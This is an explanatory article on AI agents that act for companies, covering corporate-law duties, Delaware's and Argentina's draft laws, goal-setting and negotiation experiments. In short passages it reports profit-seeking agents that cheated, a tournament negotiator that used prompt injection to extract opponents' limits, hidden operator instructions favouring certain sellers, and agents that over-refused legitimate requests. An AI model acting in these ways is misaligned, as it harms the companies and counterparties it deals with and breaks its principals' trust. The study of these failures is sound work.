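# AI agents that represent a company, negotiate its contracts and could replace its board

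## How a company acts, and what giving it an AI of its own would mean

A company is a legal person, which means it can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. It can't do any of these things by itself, so people do them on its behalf. In recent years, lawyers, technologists and a few governments have proposed handing some or all of this work to an AI agent, which is software that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending offers or making payments, without a person approving each step. An AI agent that acts for a company as a whole, rather than for a single employee or customer, is that company's AI. The more modest proposals have it negotiate the company's contracts, while the stronger ones have it do the work of the directors and executives. In 2026, officials in Argentina and the US state of Delaware put forward draft laws for companies that an AI would run.

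### From the owners to the signature

*Foundations of Corporate Law* (Armour, Hansmann and colleagues, 2017) lists five features that almost all large firms in market economies share: legal personality, limited liability, transferable shares, management delegated to a board, and ownership by the investors who supply the capital. Limited liability means that owners normally lose no more than they put into the company. Transferable shares let the owners change from one day to the next while the company keeps its property and debts.

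An AI would disturb the way a company delegates its management. Shareholders elect a board of directors, by default with one vote per share, rather than run the business themselves. They receive whatever profits the board chooses to distribute, which may be none. The board appoints the chief executive and other top managers, who act for the corporation from day to day, as the online law textbook Open Casebook explains. Delaware, where more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are registered, requires in Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* that a board manage the business or direct those who do, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise.

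Suppose a furniture maker, organised as a Delaware corporation, needs steel tubing for its chairs. The board has approved a plan to make more chairs. The chief executive has set a budget and authorised the purchasing manager to sign orders of up to $500,000. The manager collects quotes, negotiates one supplier down from $450,000 to $420,000, and signs the order on the company's behalf. The contract binds the furniture maker and its counterparty, the steel supplier. It doesn't bind the directors, the chief executive or the manager personally, and it stays in force even if the manager resigns the next morning. If the furniture maker doesn't pay, the supplier can sue it and collect from its assets. The supplier normally can't take the manager's house or, because of limited liability, the shareholders' savings.

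In legal terms, the manager is an agent acting on behalf of the furniture maker, the principal. The manager's signature binds the company because the company gave the manager authority to sign. An AI agent is a kind of software and is not automatically an agent in this legal sense. Economists speak of an "agency problem" wherever one party's welfare depends on another party who may be tempted to serve their own interests. Armour and colleagues read most of corporate law as a response to three such problems, which arise between managers and shareholders, between controlling shareholders and other shareholders, and between shareholders and the outsiders who deal with the firm, especially its creditors and employees.

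The law's main tool against disloyal or careless managers is fiduciary duty, which requires those who manage a company for others to act with loyalty and care. According to the state's own guide, *The Delaware Way*, loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the corporation and its stockholders and forbids them to use their position for private gain. Care requires them to read management's reports critically and to inform themselves before deciding, though only about what is material to the decision.

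Courts enforce the duty of loyalty more strictly than the duty of care. If the steel turns out to be overpriced, the "business judgment rule" stops a Delaware court from second-guessing a board that approved the deal carefully, in good faith and without a conflict of interest. Directors breach the duty of care only if they were grossly negligent, and even then the company's charter can exempt them from paying damages. If most of the directors secretly own the steel mill, they may lose the protection of the business judgment rule and will generally have to show that the deal was entirely fair to the company. No charter can exempt them from damages for disloyalty. This arrangement makes sense for managers who have families, salaries and investments of their own, but it is less clearly suited to an AI, which has none of these and makes unfamiliar kinds of mistakes.

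### An AI that negotiates, an AI that manages, and a company built for an AI

The mildest proposal keeps this structure. The purchasing manager gives the firm's AI a maximum price and a delivery date, and the AI exchanges offers with a dozen steel suppliers at once. Human managers still decide what the company needs and set the AI's limits, and the furniture maker is still the buyer. Little about this kind of arrangement is new. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) notes in a discussion of legal personality that electronic agents already conclude trades and negotiate digital contracts for people, and nobody had to create a new legal person to allow it.

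Under a stronger proposal, the AI would take over the work of managers or directors. It would then decide whether to buy steel at all, which chairs to make, and perhaps whether to keep the purchasing manager. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a small example, Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026 as an experiment. An AI agent called Luna hires the shop's staff and makes the decisions on stock, pricing and daily operations. Delaware's statute, as printed in Justia's *2024 Delaware Code* (2024), requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human, so an AI could do a Delaware board's work only if human directors kept the title.

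*Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a world where many jurisdictions still reserve certain offices for humans, but the people who hold them let AI systems do much or all of the work. Companies in the story automate one task after another, then the supervision of those tasks, until the remaining humans decide only the high-level arrangement of the business, and later not much of that. Nobody sets out to build an artificial chief executive. The story is not evidence that events will go this way, but it illustrates how a firm could end up under AI management without ever appointing an AI to anything, a possibility that the legal proposals tend to pass over.

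The strongest proposal changes the law so that a company can openly have an AI in charge. Delaware's draft would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, a separate legal entity whose daily affairs an AI agent manages and which has a single owner, called its member. Argentina's bill provides for a "non-human corporation", which AI would operate. An AIC could buy the steel in its own name, at the AI's direction, without any human having considered the order.

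In all of these arrangements, the company still buys the steel, and the AI replaces only its purchasing manager or board. Advocates of electronic personhood would instead make the AI itself the legal person, so that the software would own the tubing and owe the $420,000. According to *From Slaves to Synths?*, they argue that systems which exercise independent judgment should have rights and obligations of their own. No legal system has gone that far, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on legal infrastructure for autonomous systems. A tribunal rejected a similar argument from Air Canada, which claimed that the chatbot on its website was in effect a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

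The distinction between a company and its AI has practical consequences even when the AI makes every decision. If the owner replaced the software, the company would still owe its steel supplier and would have the same bank account to pay from. If the software itself owed the money, the supplier would have to work out which copy or version had made the promise, and whether that copy owned anything.

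### From the Personless Corporation to the drafts of 2026

In 1986, before any software could run a company, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined one with nobody in it. Reyes (2021) retells the story in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*. An entrepreneur named Rupert Personless and several partners incorporate a business to make widgets. Personless Corporation hires workers, runs factories and sells shares to the public. The founders retire and professional managers take control. Then the company buys back all of its own shares, dismisses every employee and transfers the management to computers, while the factory keeps producing widgets. Dan-Cohen claimed that the company's legal position hardly changes throughout. With or without people, it can enforce its contracts and property rights, and it must do what it has promised. It even continues to support friendly political candidates and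 give to local charities.

Dan-Cohen was writing about ordinary corporations. Calling a corporation a person invites people to reason about it as if it were an individual. Dan-Cohen preferred to compare it to an "intelligent machine", because that comparison makes the reader look at how the organisation really works. In the story, computers replace the managers and the share buy-back removes the owners, but these changes need not go together. An AI could run a company with ordinary shareholders, and most current proposals are of that kind. Delaware's draft requires an owner. By contrast, Weeks points out in *An AI for a CEO?* that human shareholders are optional in the Argentine president's framing.

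Legal scholars often dismiss the Personless Corporation as implausible. Reyes argued in 2021 that this was no longer justified, because machine learning and blockchain software (programs that run on a ledger shared among many computers) had made something close to it possible.

In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, the computer scientist Kuipers (2012) argued that people who worry about sharing the world with artificial agents already share it with some, namely large corporations. A standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. Kuipers argued that a corporation fits this definition because it has goals, makes plans and spends resources to carry them out. He also argued that a large company's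 agency is distinct from that of any one member, since Apple was able to fire its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which could not have happened if Jobs and Apple had been the same agent.

Kuipers did not think that this made a corporation a person, and suggested "legal agent" as a less misleading term than "legal person". In his view, a corporation has no consciousness worth the name, and therefore no conscience, and it has no imagination either. Most of its knowledge is in its members' heads and skills, and it relies on their creativity and, with luck, their moral sense. Near the end of the essay, he imagines a dystopia in which a corporation, perhaps in finance, has no humans at all, not even shareholders. His low opinion of machine creativity dates from 2012 and would need to be argued again today, but his point about conscience has held up better. If a company's only moral sense comes from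 its people, replacing them removes it unless somebody builds a substitute.

How big a step an AI-run company would be depends a good deal on how much the humans inside a company ever contributed to its legal nature. Watson (2021) thinks that the modern business corporation has been separate from human beings since the seventeenth century, when the boards of the English East India Company came under a duty to serve the shareholders' capital rather than the shareholders themselves. *From Slaves to Synths?* argues nearly the opposite, that corporations are aggregations of humans and their decisions can ultimately be traced to human agents and shareholders. Both descriptions fit the furniture maker. The steel contract belongs to the company alone, but a court that wanted to know why the company signed it could call the purchasing manager as a witness. Dan-Cohen's story shows that contract and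 property rules can work without tracing decisions to people, but it doesn't show this for the rest of the law, including punishment and fiduciary duty, which both rely heavily on such tracing.

In 2023 Daniel Gervais and John Nay argued in the journal *Science* that several US states have no clear legal bar to a company that an AI agent runs alone. Draft laws followed in Argentina and Delaware. President Javier Milei sent the Argentine Senate a bill in May 2026 (PYMNTS, *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, 2026). The committee debate stalled, then resumed in August (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026). In July, Nay, who is also founder and chief executive of the company Norm Ai, announced the AIC with Delaware's Secretary of State. By 19 November nobody had introduced that draft in the state's legislature.

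### What supporters hope for and what they have to settle

Much of the appeal is speed. A board cannot look at every order, and the duty of care does not require it to. A firm's AI could in principle read all of the company's contracts and negotiate with every supplier on the same afternoon. It could also apply the same limits to the thousandth order as to the first, which purchasing managers don't always do when they are tired. But it would repeat an error just as consistently, and if many firms used the same software, the error would occur at all of them at once. In the invented history of 2041, researchers still worry about mass errors of this sort.

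Of the hoped-for benefits of a company AI, less self-dealing has the most law behind it, but the AI might not prevent it entirely. The AI has no private interests in the human sense, such as a relative's business to favor or a bonus to protect, which would seem to remove the conflicts that Delaware courts police most strictly. However, it may still pursue the wrong goal because someone specified it badly, and the business that supplies the underlying model has interests of its own.

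Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, argue that autonomous software will do business whatever legislators do. They think it is better to give AI-run companies a legal form, with a log of their activities and a defined entity to sue for damages, than to let the software move offshore. They have a stake in the proposal, because Norm Ai leads the partnership developing the framework for industry and Patibanda-Sanchez would sit on the committee that admits companies to the test. Their prediction about offshore migration may be right, but they offer no evidence for it.

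Faster bargaining leaves some questions of governance unanswered. One is whether the law recognises the firm's AI as a legal person, or as able to act for one. The steel supplier needs to know that a promise from the AI binds the furniture maker.

Accountability is harder. In a note on the Argentine bill, the law firm Trowers imagines an AI chief executive in 2076 that owns the company's assets, signs its contracts and cannot go to prison. A company cannot go to prison either, but *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that the threat of punishment works because the consequences can reach the humans who control the company. Without those humans, a fine would only take money from the company's account, and there may be no one who minds the loss.

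Ownership has two layers that ordinary companies seldom need to separate. Shareholders, or an AIC's member, own the company. The company may own its AI or rent it from a model provider, the business that trained and supplies the model. Anyone who can rewrite the AI's instructions also has some control over the company, which a share register would not show.

*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) distinguishes legal agency from moral agency. Its model of a moral agent is the adult human, and its standard example of a non-human, collective legal agent is the corporation, which can own property, make contracts and sue in its own name. A company's AI could therefore sign a contract for steel, and bind the company to pay for it, without being something anyone could fairly blame. Whether an AI could ever be fairly blamed, when other people chose its goals and can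 change them, is a question about free will, and belongs more to philosophy than to company law.

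## Deciding what the firm's AI should want

Before an AI can act for a company, somebody has to tell it what the company's interests are. Sometimes this takes no theory: the furniture maker would rather pay $420,000 for its steel than $450,000. But suppose the cheaper supplier will only sell finished chair frames, on a ten-year contract that would put the company's own welders out of work. Whether that deal is good for the company depends on what one thinks a company is for, which corporate lawyers have argued about for almost a century.

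### Four accounts of a company's interests

The dominant answer is shareholder value. Shareholders receive what is left after the company has paid everyone else, so directors should make that remainder as large as possible. The AI would be told something like "maximise the value of the shares, within the law". This is the easiest goal to write down, but it leaves the time horizon open. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article on how boards should decide about adopting AI, distinguishes the short-term interests of shareholders from the long-term interests of the company itself. An AI with a one-year horizon might cancel apprenticeships that an AI with a ten-year horizon would pay for.

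Many economists describe the firm instead as a "nexus of contracts", a web of agreements among people who each expect to gain from working together. On this view, the company has no interests apart from theirs. The AI would be instructed to keep the company's promises to workers, lenders and suppliers, and then to maximise what remains for the shareholders, whose own bargain entitles them to it. The result is usually close to maximising shareholder value, because scholars in this tradition tend to think that contracts can adequately protect everyone else. The main difference is that the company's promises limit what the AI may do for profit. Someone must still decide how strict that limit is, because some economists would let a company break a contract and pay damages whenever that is cheaper.

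Blair and Stout (1999), in *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law*, object that people often can't write the contracts they would need. A designer may spend five years learning the furniture maker's machines, and an investor may put money into a press that makes only its chairs. Neither can take the investment elsewhere, and nobody can say how much of the profit each of them produced. If they agree on the shares in advance, each is tempted to slack off and rely on the other's effort. If they divide the profit later, they will waste time and money fighting over it. Blair and Stout's solution, adapted from the economists Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales, is for everyone to hand control to someone outside the team. In a public company this outsider is the board. Its directors are trustees for the corporation itself, and their job is to balance the competing interests in a way that "keeps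 everyone happy enough that the productive coalition stays together".

An AI with this job would have to make sure every group whose investment the company needs does better by staying than by leaving. The theory doesn't promise anyone a fair share. A modest premium is enough to keep a group in the team, and Blair and Stout think political power may do more than economics to decide how the rest is divided. They limit the theory mainly to public companies with many scattered shareholders. Two decades later, Bratton (2021) judged the model favourably in *Team Production Revisited*.

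Blair and Stout's directors take orders from none of the groups, but an AI would follow instructions written by somebody who probably works for the shareholders or the managers. This could make the AI partial, even though it has invested nothing in the company and has no use for a share of the profits. An AI might also have to settle more disputes than a board does. Blair and Stout expect the board to settle few, because people would rather compromise than risk a ruling from directors who may be erratic or ill-informed. If an AI gave quick and predictable rulings, employees might bring it disputes they would otherwise have settled themselves.

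A company can also state its purpose in its founding documents, for example to make durable furniture and keep the factory in its home town. The AI would then pursue that purpose and treat profit as a means to it. Experience with human boards suggests two opposite dangers. The first is what the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift", in which the profit motive escapes the governance structure meant to contain it. The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita thinks that unusual governance structures struggle to prevent this, and he knows of no corporate planner who has found a foolproof way to do so. His argument, which concerns OpenAI's governance, appears in Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023). The second danger is "Ben & Jerry's risk", the subject of a paper reported on by Governance Intelligence, in which insulated guardians of a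 mission overreach and damage both the investors and the mission. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it agreed to a largely self-perpetuating board that would protect the brand's social mission, but the arrangement eventually broke down. An AI that held rigidly to a written purpose might drift less than human directors, but it would probably be more likely to overreach.

### A choice between two contracts

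Suppose the furniture maker has to choose between two long-term supply contracts. Contract A replaces the welding shop with bought-in frames. It gains the shareholders $10 million and costs the workers $6 million. Contract B keeps most of the welders, gains the shareholders $7 million and costs the workers $1 million. Let *w* be the weight that the AI gives to a dollar lost by workers, compared with a dollar gained by shareholders. The AI then scores the contracts as follows:

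- Contract A: 10 − 6*w*
- Contract B: 7 − *w*

The two contracts score equally when 3 = 5*w*, or *w* = 0.6. The AI signs contract A when *w* is below 0.6 and contract B when it is above. At *w* = 0.5, A scores 7 and B scores 6.5. At *w* = 1, A scores 4 and B scores 6.

An AI that pursues only shareholder value has a *w* of zero and signs A, unless it expects the loss of skilled welders to cost the shareholders more than $3 million later. An AI that follows the nexus-of-contracts view also starts from zero, but first checks whether A breaks a promise to the workers. On this view, the workers could also bargain for B. Moving from A to B saves them $5 million and costs the shareholders only $3 million, so they could offer to give up $4 million in pay in return. The shareholders would then gain $11 million and the workers would lose $5 million, which is better for both than A. If bargaining were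 easy, the two sides would agree on B whatever the value of *w*. In practice, several hundred welders, clerks and drivers would have to agree on who gives up what, and trust the company to honour the deal for ten years. Blair and Stout's theory is about cases where such an agreement is too difficult.

Team production theory mostly supplies a minimum, which is that no member of the team should be left worse off than if they quit. If the workers' jobs are worth $5 million more to them than their next-best jobs, contract A falls below that minimum and the AI has to reject it. If the jobs are worth $8 million more, the team survives under either contract, and the theory's minimum doesn't determine which one the AI should choose. Blair and Stout describe the corporation's interests as a "joint welfare function" of everyone who makes such investments, but they don't specify how much weight each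 person's interests should get. A stated purpose of keeping the factory in its home town might rule out contract A, if a factory without its welding shop no longer counts as the same factory.

Computer science research has the same gap. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that serves several people as maximising a weighted sum of their interests, subject to rules about authority and privacy. Each weight is "externally specified", which means someone outside the model has to choose it.

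Company law doesn't choose it either. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* compares statutes in several countries with a British legal heritage:

- Australia, Ireland and South Africa don't mention workers in the directors' duty to act in the company's interests, though boards may consider them.
- The United Kingdom requires directors to "have regard to" employees while promoting the company's success for its shareholders.
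- Canada and New Zealand expressly permit boards to consider other groups, although New Zealand's government has proposed removing that provision.
- India tells directors to serve workers, shareholders and the community as well as the company itself, and to protect the environment, without ranking any of them.

None of these laws gives a figure for *w* or a method for finding one. Judges have called themselves "ill-equipped" to weigh such considerations and leave the matter to directors as a commercial decision. According to the *Directors' duties* article, a British board that lays off workers is probably safe from challenge if its minutes show that it gave employees' interests even a cursory look. A human board can therefore choose contract A without saying how much weight it gave the welders' $6 million.

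### Why a written goal goes wrong

Even if the owners agreed on *w* = 0.6, the AI would still need a way to measure the workers' losses. If it used payroll records, a dismissal would count as a loss, but a move to permanent night shifts would count as no loss, or even as a gain if night work pays extra. An AI that minimised the recorded loss would tend to favour contracts that hurt workers in ways the records miss. Share prices and customer ratings have similar gaps, and a stronger optimiser will generally find more of them.

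Unforeseen cases are harder to deal with. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, takes the example of a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction specifies a target and a budget, but not which websites the agent may use, when it must ask permission, or whether it may delegate to other agents. A human employee would guess most of these limits and know that the boss doesn't want to be sued. Today's language models can guess many of them too, but not reliably, and in business trials some agents told to make money have cheated to do so. Kolt treats this as a new form of the old problem of getting an agent to serve a principal, and argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well on software whose decisions are fast and hard to interpret.

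The AI may also receive instructions from several people at once. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent's developer, the organisation that deploys it, its operator and its user may all have claims on its behaviour, and that deciding whose claim comes first is partly a question of governance that engineering can't settle. At the furniture maker, the sales director might tell the AI to promise delivery in March while the factory manager tells it to promise nothing before May.

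Yang and colleagues tested 26 language models on conflicts of this kind. In one scenario, a chief executive orders a halt to a project, while an engineer asks the AI to continue it and post updates on a personal blog. The models had to decide which instructions to accept, based on each person's rank and the company's overall objective, and then carry them out. Nearly all of them followed instructions less accurately when the users disagreed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, and GLM-5.3, the best model overall, from 94.2% to 91.2%. Newer models may well close most of this gap. But the researchers had fixed the order of authority beforehand, so the test had a right answer and doesn't show how well a model would balance shareholders against welders when nobody has ranked them. The researchers describe that order as a feature of the benchmark, not a recommendation, and warn that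 ranking people by seniority alone could reinforce existing imbalances of power.

Some conflicting instructions may be secret. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) considers a shopping agent whose operator, a platform company, has told it to favour certain sellers even when they charge more. A human agent who did this to a client would breach the duty of loyalty. If the furniture maker rented a purchasing AI with similar hidden instructions, it could overpay for steel for years, even if the goal it wrote for the AI had no apparent flaws.

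Training can give a model a different goal from the one in its instructions. Developers train language models to help whoever is talking to them, but an AI that negotiates for a company spends much of its time talking to the other side. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives the example of an agent selling a used car, with instructions to ask for $15,000 and keep the seller's $12,000 minimum secret. When the buyer asks for the lowest acceptable price, the agent tries to be helpful and reveals it.

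Li and Shi tested 13 models on tasks of this sort. Nine failed in about a fifth of cases or fewer. Three failed in more than half, mostly because they refused legitimate requests, such as summarising the client's own notes. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate for customers, so the company has an interest in a solution. Even so, neither remedy in the study, a set of seven loyalty rules and a form of extra training, could reduce both leaks and needless refusals below a certain point. Reducing one increased the other. A better-written goal would therefore help the furniture maker only as far as the model's training lets it follow that goal.

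### What Delaware's draft fixes and leaves open

The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), defines an AI agent as software that acts "to implement specific, predetermined goals" without routine human supervision. Anyone who forms an AIC must file a public statement of purpose that describes in reasonable detail what its business is and how far it extends. The purpose can be for profit or not, and can be anything lawful except banking. If the AIC acts outside its purpose, a creditor or a state official can ask a court to dissolve it. An owner who allows such business is also liable if they knew, or should have known, that it was outside the purpose.

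The AI must also follow an operating agreement, which sets out the relations between the AIC and its owner. This agreement must summarise the AI's structure, abilities and training, and it can't change the statement of purpose.

These rules specify what business the company is in much better than they specify whose interests count. "Making and selling steel-framed chairs" would probably be an acceptable purpose with a little more detail, and both contract A and contract B fit it. The owner could put a value for *w* in the operating agreement but doesn't have to, and only the AIC and the owner may enforce that agreement, so the welders could not. The bill also doesn't require anyone to write down the "specific, predetermined goals" in its definition, or to check that they match the public purpose. An AIC could file a purpose about affordable chairs while its AI was instructed to maximise quarterly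 cash.

Fiduciary duties only partly fill this gap. The bill expressly gives the owner duties of loyalty and care to the AIC, but gives the AI neither. A court might still find that the AI owes a duty of loyalty, since the bill calls it an agent of the AIC and lets general legal principles apply where it is silent. But the AI would then be loyal to a purpose that the owner can amend at any time. With a single owner, the AIC also resembles the closely held companies that Blair and Stout mostly exclude from their theory. Without other instructions, its AI would probably serve the owner.

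### Could the AI be a stakeholder?

*Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* discusses whether a company's AI could be one of the stakeholders its board should consider, though it calls the idea speculative. It starts from the management scholar Edward Freeman's definition of a stakeholder as any group or individual that can affect, or is affected by, the achievement of an organisation's objectives. An AI that does much of a company's work seems to fit this definition. It is not a legal person, but neither is the environment, which company law already recognises as something directors should consider. The article suggests that team production theory best supports the idea, since AI agents may become indispensable members of the team.

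It is hard to say what the AI's interests would be. The article proposes that its interest is to serve the company by doing its assigned tasks as well as possible, and that human oversight, maintenance and audits would respect this interest. It therefore expects little conflict between the AI and the shareholders. But counting this interest only gives the company's goal extra weight. Suppose the furniture maker's AI has to maximise shareholder value, and the board adds the AI's "interest" in doing so to the shareholders' gains, at half their worth. The scores become 15 − 6*w* and 10.5 − *w*, so the workers' losses need a weight *w* above 0.9, instead of 0.6, before the board picks contract B. The board would be less likely to protect the welders, even though the AI gains nothing from their losses.

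Team production theory doesn't really support the proposal either. Blair and Stout want the board to protect people who put something into the company that they can't take back, because they would otherwise contribute less. An AI has no savings or career to withhold, although the business that supplies it might hold something back. If the AI is doing the board's job, making it a member of the team would destroy the neutrality that qualified it for that job. The case would be different if an AI could suffer, since it would then have interests that didn't depend on the company's goals. But the article treats today's AI as non-sentient and bases its argument on the AI's role as a sort of worker.

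### Human boards also have vague aims

Demanding a precise goal from an AI may seem unfair, since no board has one. Directors pursue vague and often conflicting aims, and their companies still function. But companies run by people also chase bad proxies. In *The alignment problem is not new*, O'Reilly borrows the science fiction writer Charlie Stross's description of corporations as "slow AIs" and argues that the command to increase profits has already led them to treat people as costs. If that is right, human directors are not much of a safeguard against a badly chosen goal.

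This reply is enough to answer one objection, that an AI can't run a company until philosophers and lawyers have agreed on what companies are for. An AI built on a language model can be told to "act in the best interests of the company", just as a board is, and it will pick one of the two contracts without being given a value for *w*. Its choices will imply one. If it picks contract A when the workers would lose less than $6 million under it, and B when they would lose more, its implied *w* is 0.6. An owner, a union or a regulator could estimate this by asking the AI to choose between a few hundred invented pairs of contracts, provided that it behaves in tests as it does at work. Few boards would sit through the same test and answer candidly.

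A vague aim is safer with a board than with an AI. Directors disagree with one another about the company's interests, they hear from people who know the welders, and shareholders can vote them out. An AI's implied weight comes largely from training its provider did for other reasons, and it could affect thousands of contracts before anyone noticed it. Measuring that weight and writing down a better one would help, but if a company wrote down 0.3, its union could use the figure in the next pay talks. Many companies would probably prefer to keep the instruction vague.

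## How the firm's AI would negotiate a contract

Even if a company leaves its overall purpose vague, it has to give its AI some numbers before sending it to buy steel. Suppose the furniture maker needs 5,000 bundles of steel tubing. Its purchasing manager tells the firm's AI to pay at most $100 a bundle, to get the steel within 60 days, and to ask before accepting unusual terms. With this mandate, the AI estimates what the supplier would accept, exchanges offers, trades price against delivery and warranty, checks the result against its limits, signs, and files a record. Every step can go wrong, and many of the possible failures have occurred in experiments.

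### The price between two limits

The $100 is the furniture maker's reservation value, the worst price it would accept. Suppose the supplier's is $70, because anything less wouldn't cover its costs. At a price *p* between the two, the furniture maker gains 100 − *p* on each bundle and the supplier gains *p* − 70. Their combined gain is always $30, so bargaining over price alone only decides how they split it.

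In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution for two equally placed bargainers, which is to choose the price that makes the product of their gains as large as possible. Nash proved that no other rule wastes nothing, treats both sides alike, ignores the units in which they measure their gains, and stays the same when they rule out a deal they wouldn't have chosen anyway. Here the product is:

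(100 − *p*)(*p* − 70) = −*p*² + 170*p* − 7,000

It is largest where its slope, 170 − 2*p*, equals zero. So *p* = 85, each side gains $15 a bundle, and the order costs $425,000.

Now suppose a rival supplier offers the same tubing at $80. The furniture maker would no longer pay anyone more than $80, so the product becomes (80 − *p*)(*p* − 70) and the price falls to $75. The rival's offer saves the furniture maker $50,000 even though the furniture maker buys nothing from the rival. (Some later bargaining models treat a rival offer only as a ceiling on the price, which would put the price at $80.) An AI that can collect a dozen quotes in an afternoon might therefore save more by finding such offers than by arguing well.

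Nash's solution already assumes that each side knows the other's limit, so a leak does the most harm when the other side can also make a final offer. If the supplier learns that the limit is $100 and can credibly refuse to negotiate further, it can ask for $99.99, because the furniture maker is still a cent better off accepting. The order then costs almost $500,000. If the furniture maker had a rival offer of $80, it could reject that ultimatum.

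Impatience also affects the price. In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, the two sides take turns making offers, and each round of delay makes a deal worth less to them. Let *b* and *s* be the fractions of a gain that the buyer and the seller keep after waiting one more round. If the buyer makes the first offer, its share of the $30 is (1 − *s*)/(1 − *bs*). When both fractions are 0.9, the buyer gets about 53% and pays $84.21. If the furniture maker is running out of steel and *b* drops to 0.4, its share falls to about 16% and it pays $95.31.

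A company can set how patiently its AI negotiates. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract between AI agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. They told both agents how patient each side was. Patience accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that their design could explain. A round of AI bargaining takes seconds, so a company whose steel is running out could tell its AI to bargain as if it could wait all year. In practice, though, the supplier's AI wouldn't see that setting and would have good reason to doubt any claim about it.

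### Guessing one limit and hiding the other

The firm's AI has to use steel prices, old invoices and other quotes to estimate the supplier's limit, the lowest price it would accept. Suppose the company would pay up to $100 a bundle and the AI can make only one offer. It thinks the supplier's limit is equally likely to be $70 or $90. Offering $90 always succeeds and gains the company $10 a bundle, while offering $70 succeeds half the time and gains $30, for an average of $15. The AI should therefore offer $70, even though half the time it will lose a deal that would have suited both companies. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when both sides hide their limits and can't be sure a worthwhile deal exists, no bargaining procedure secures every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy.

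AI agents have trouble keeping their company's price limit secret. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property, with each model playing both buyer and seller against every other. They gave the buyers budgets ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's cost, and told them not to reveal the budget unless they had to. Many buyers revealed it as soon as the seller asked. Some sellers then raised their offers towards the budget, and some buyers paid more than the list price.

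A generous budget also made buyers settle too early. The average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller with the largest budget than with the smallest. Part of that gap may exist because a buyer with little money can only close a deal at a low price. The furniture maker should still give its AI a target price as well as a maximum, and base the maximum on what the steel is worth to the company rather than on how much money is in the budget.

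Some opponents will try to make the agent reveal its limit. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The agents bargained over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer, in 180,098 negotiations including the preliminary round. One of the agents that claimed the most value used prompt injection, sending text that the other side's model mistakes for an instruction. It made opponents disclose what they were prepared to offer. When they proposed something worse, it asked how it was supposed to do that, a line taken from the negotiation coach Chris Voss. Its opponents came away dissatisfied, and it ranked in the bottom 12% for the impression it left. That would matter to a supplier hoping for another order next year, but the tournament didn't include repeat business.

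One defence is to keep the $100 figure out of the negotiating AI. A separate program could store the figure and report to the AI only whether a proposed price is acceptable. The AI then couldn't leak the figure, but it would plan its concessions less well without it.

Another approach puts a neutral AI between the parties. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) describes a model that learns each side's interests in confidence and proposes an agreement, which takes effect only if both accept. Neither side then needs to extract secrets from the other. But the furniture maker would still have a reason to tell the neutral AI that its limit was $80, and it would have to trust whoever ran the system.

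### Tone, timing and the first offer

Vaccaro and colleagues scored each agent's instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (firmness in pressing its own case). Warm agents did better overall, mainly because they reached more deals. When negotiations did end in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and dominant agents earned more than less dominant ones. But Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, notes in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating however rudely the other behaves. This fits the arithmetic above, since a supplier with no other customers would do worse by walking away.

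Other experiments give less support to politeness. In *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that specially built statistical agents gained more than humans or language models by making aggressive proposals, which the other players often rejected.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the agents' tone made no detectable difference. For a week, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings without human approval of individual deals. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. Some employees had asked their agents to be friendly, and others had asked them to bargain hard. Hard bargainers sold at higher prices, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices. With only 69 participants, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect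 that a tournament of 180,000 negotiations would detect.

An agent's preparation may matter more than its tone. The tournament's best all-round agent worked out its goals, its walk-away price and the other side's likely priorities before sending its first message, and hid this analysis from its opponents. Human negotiators get the same advice but often don't have time to follow it.

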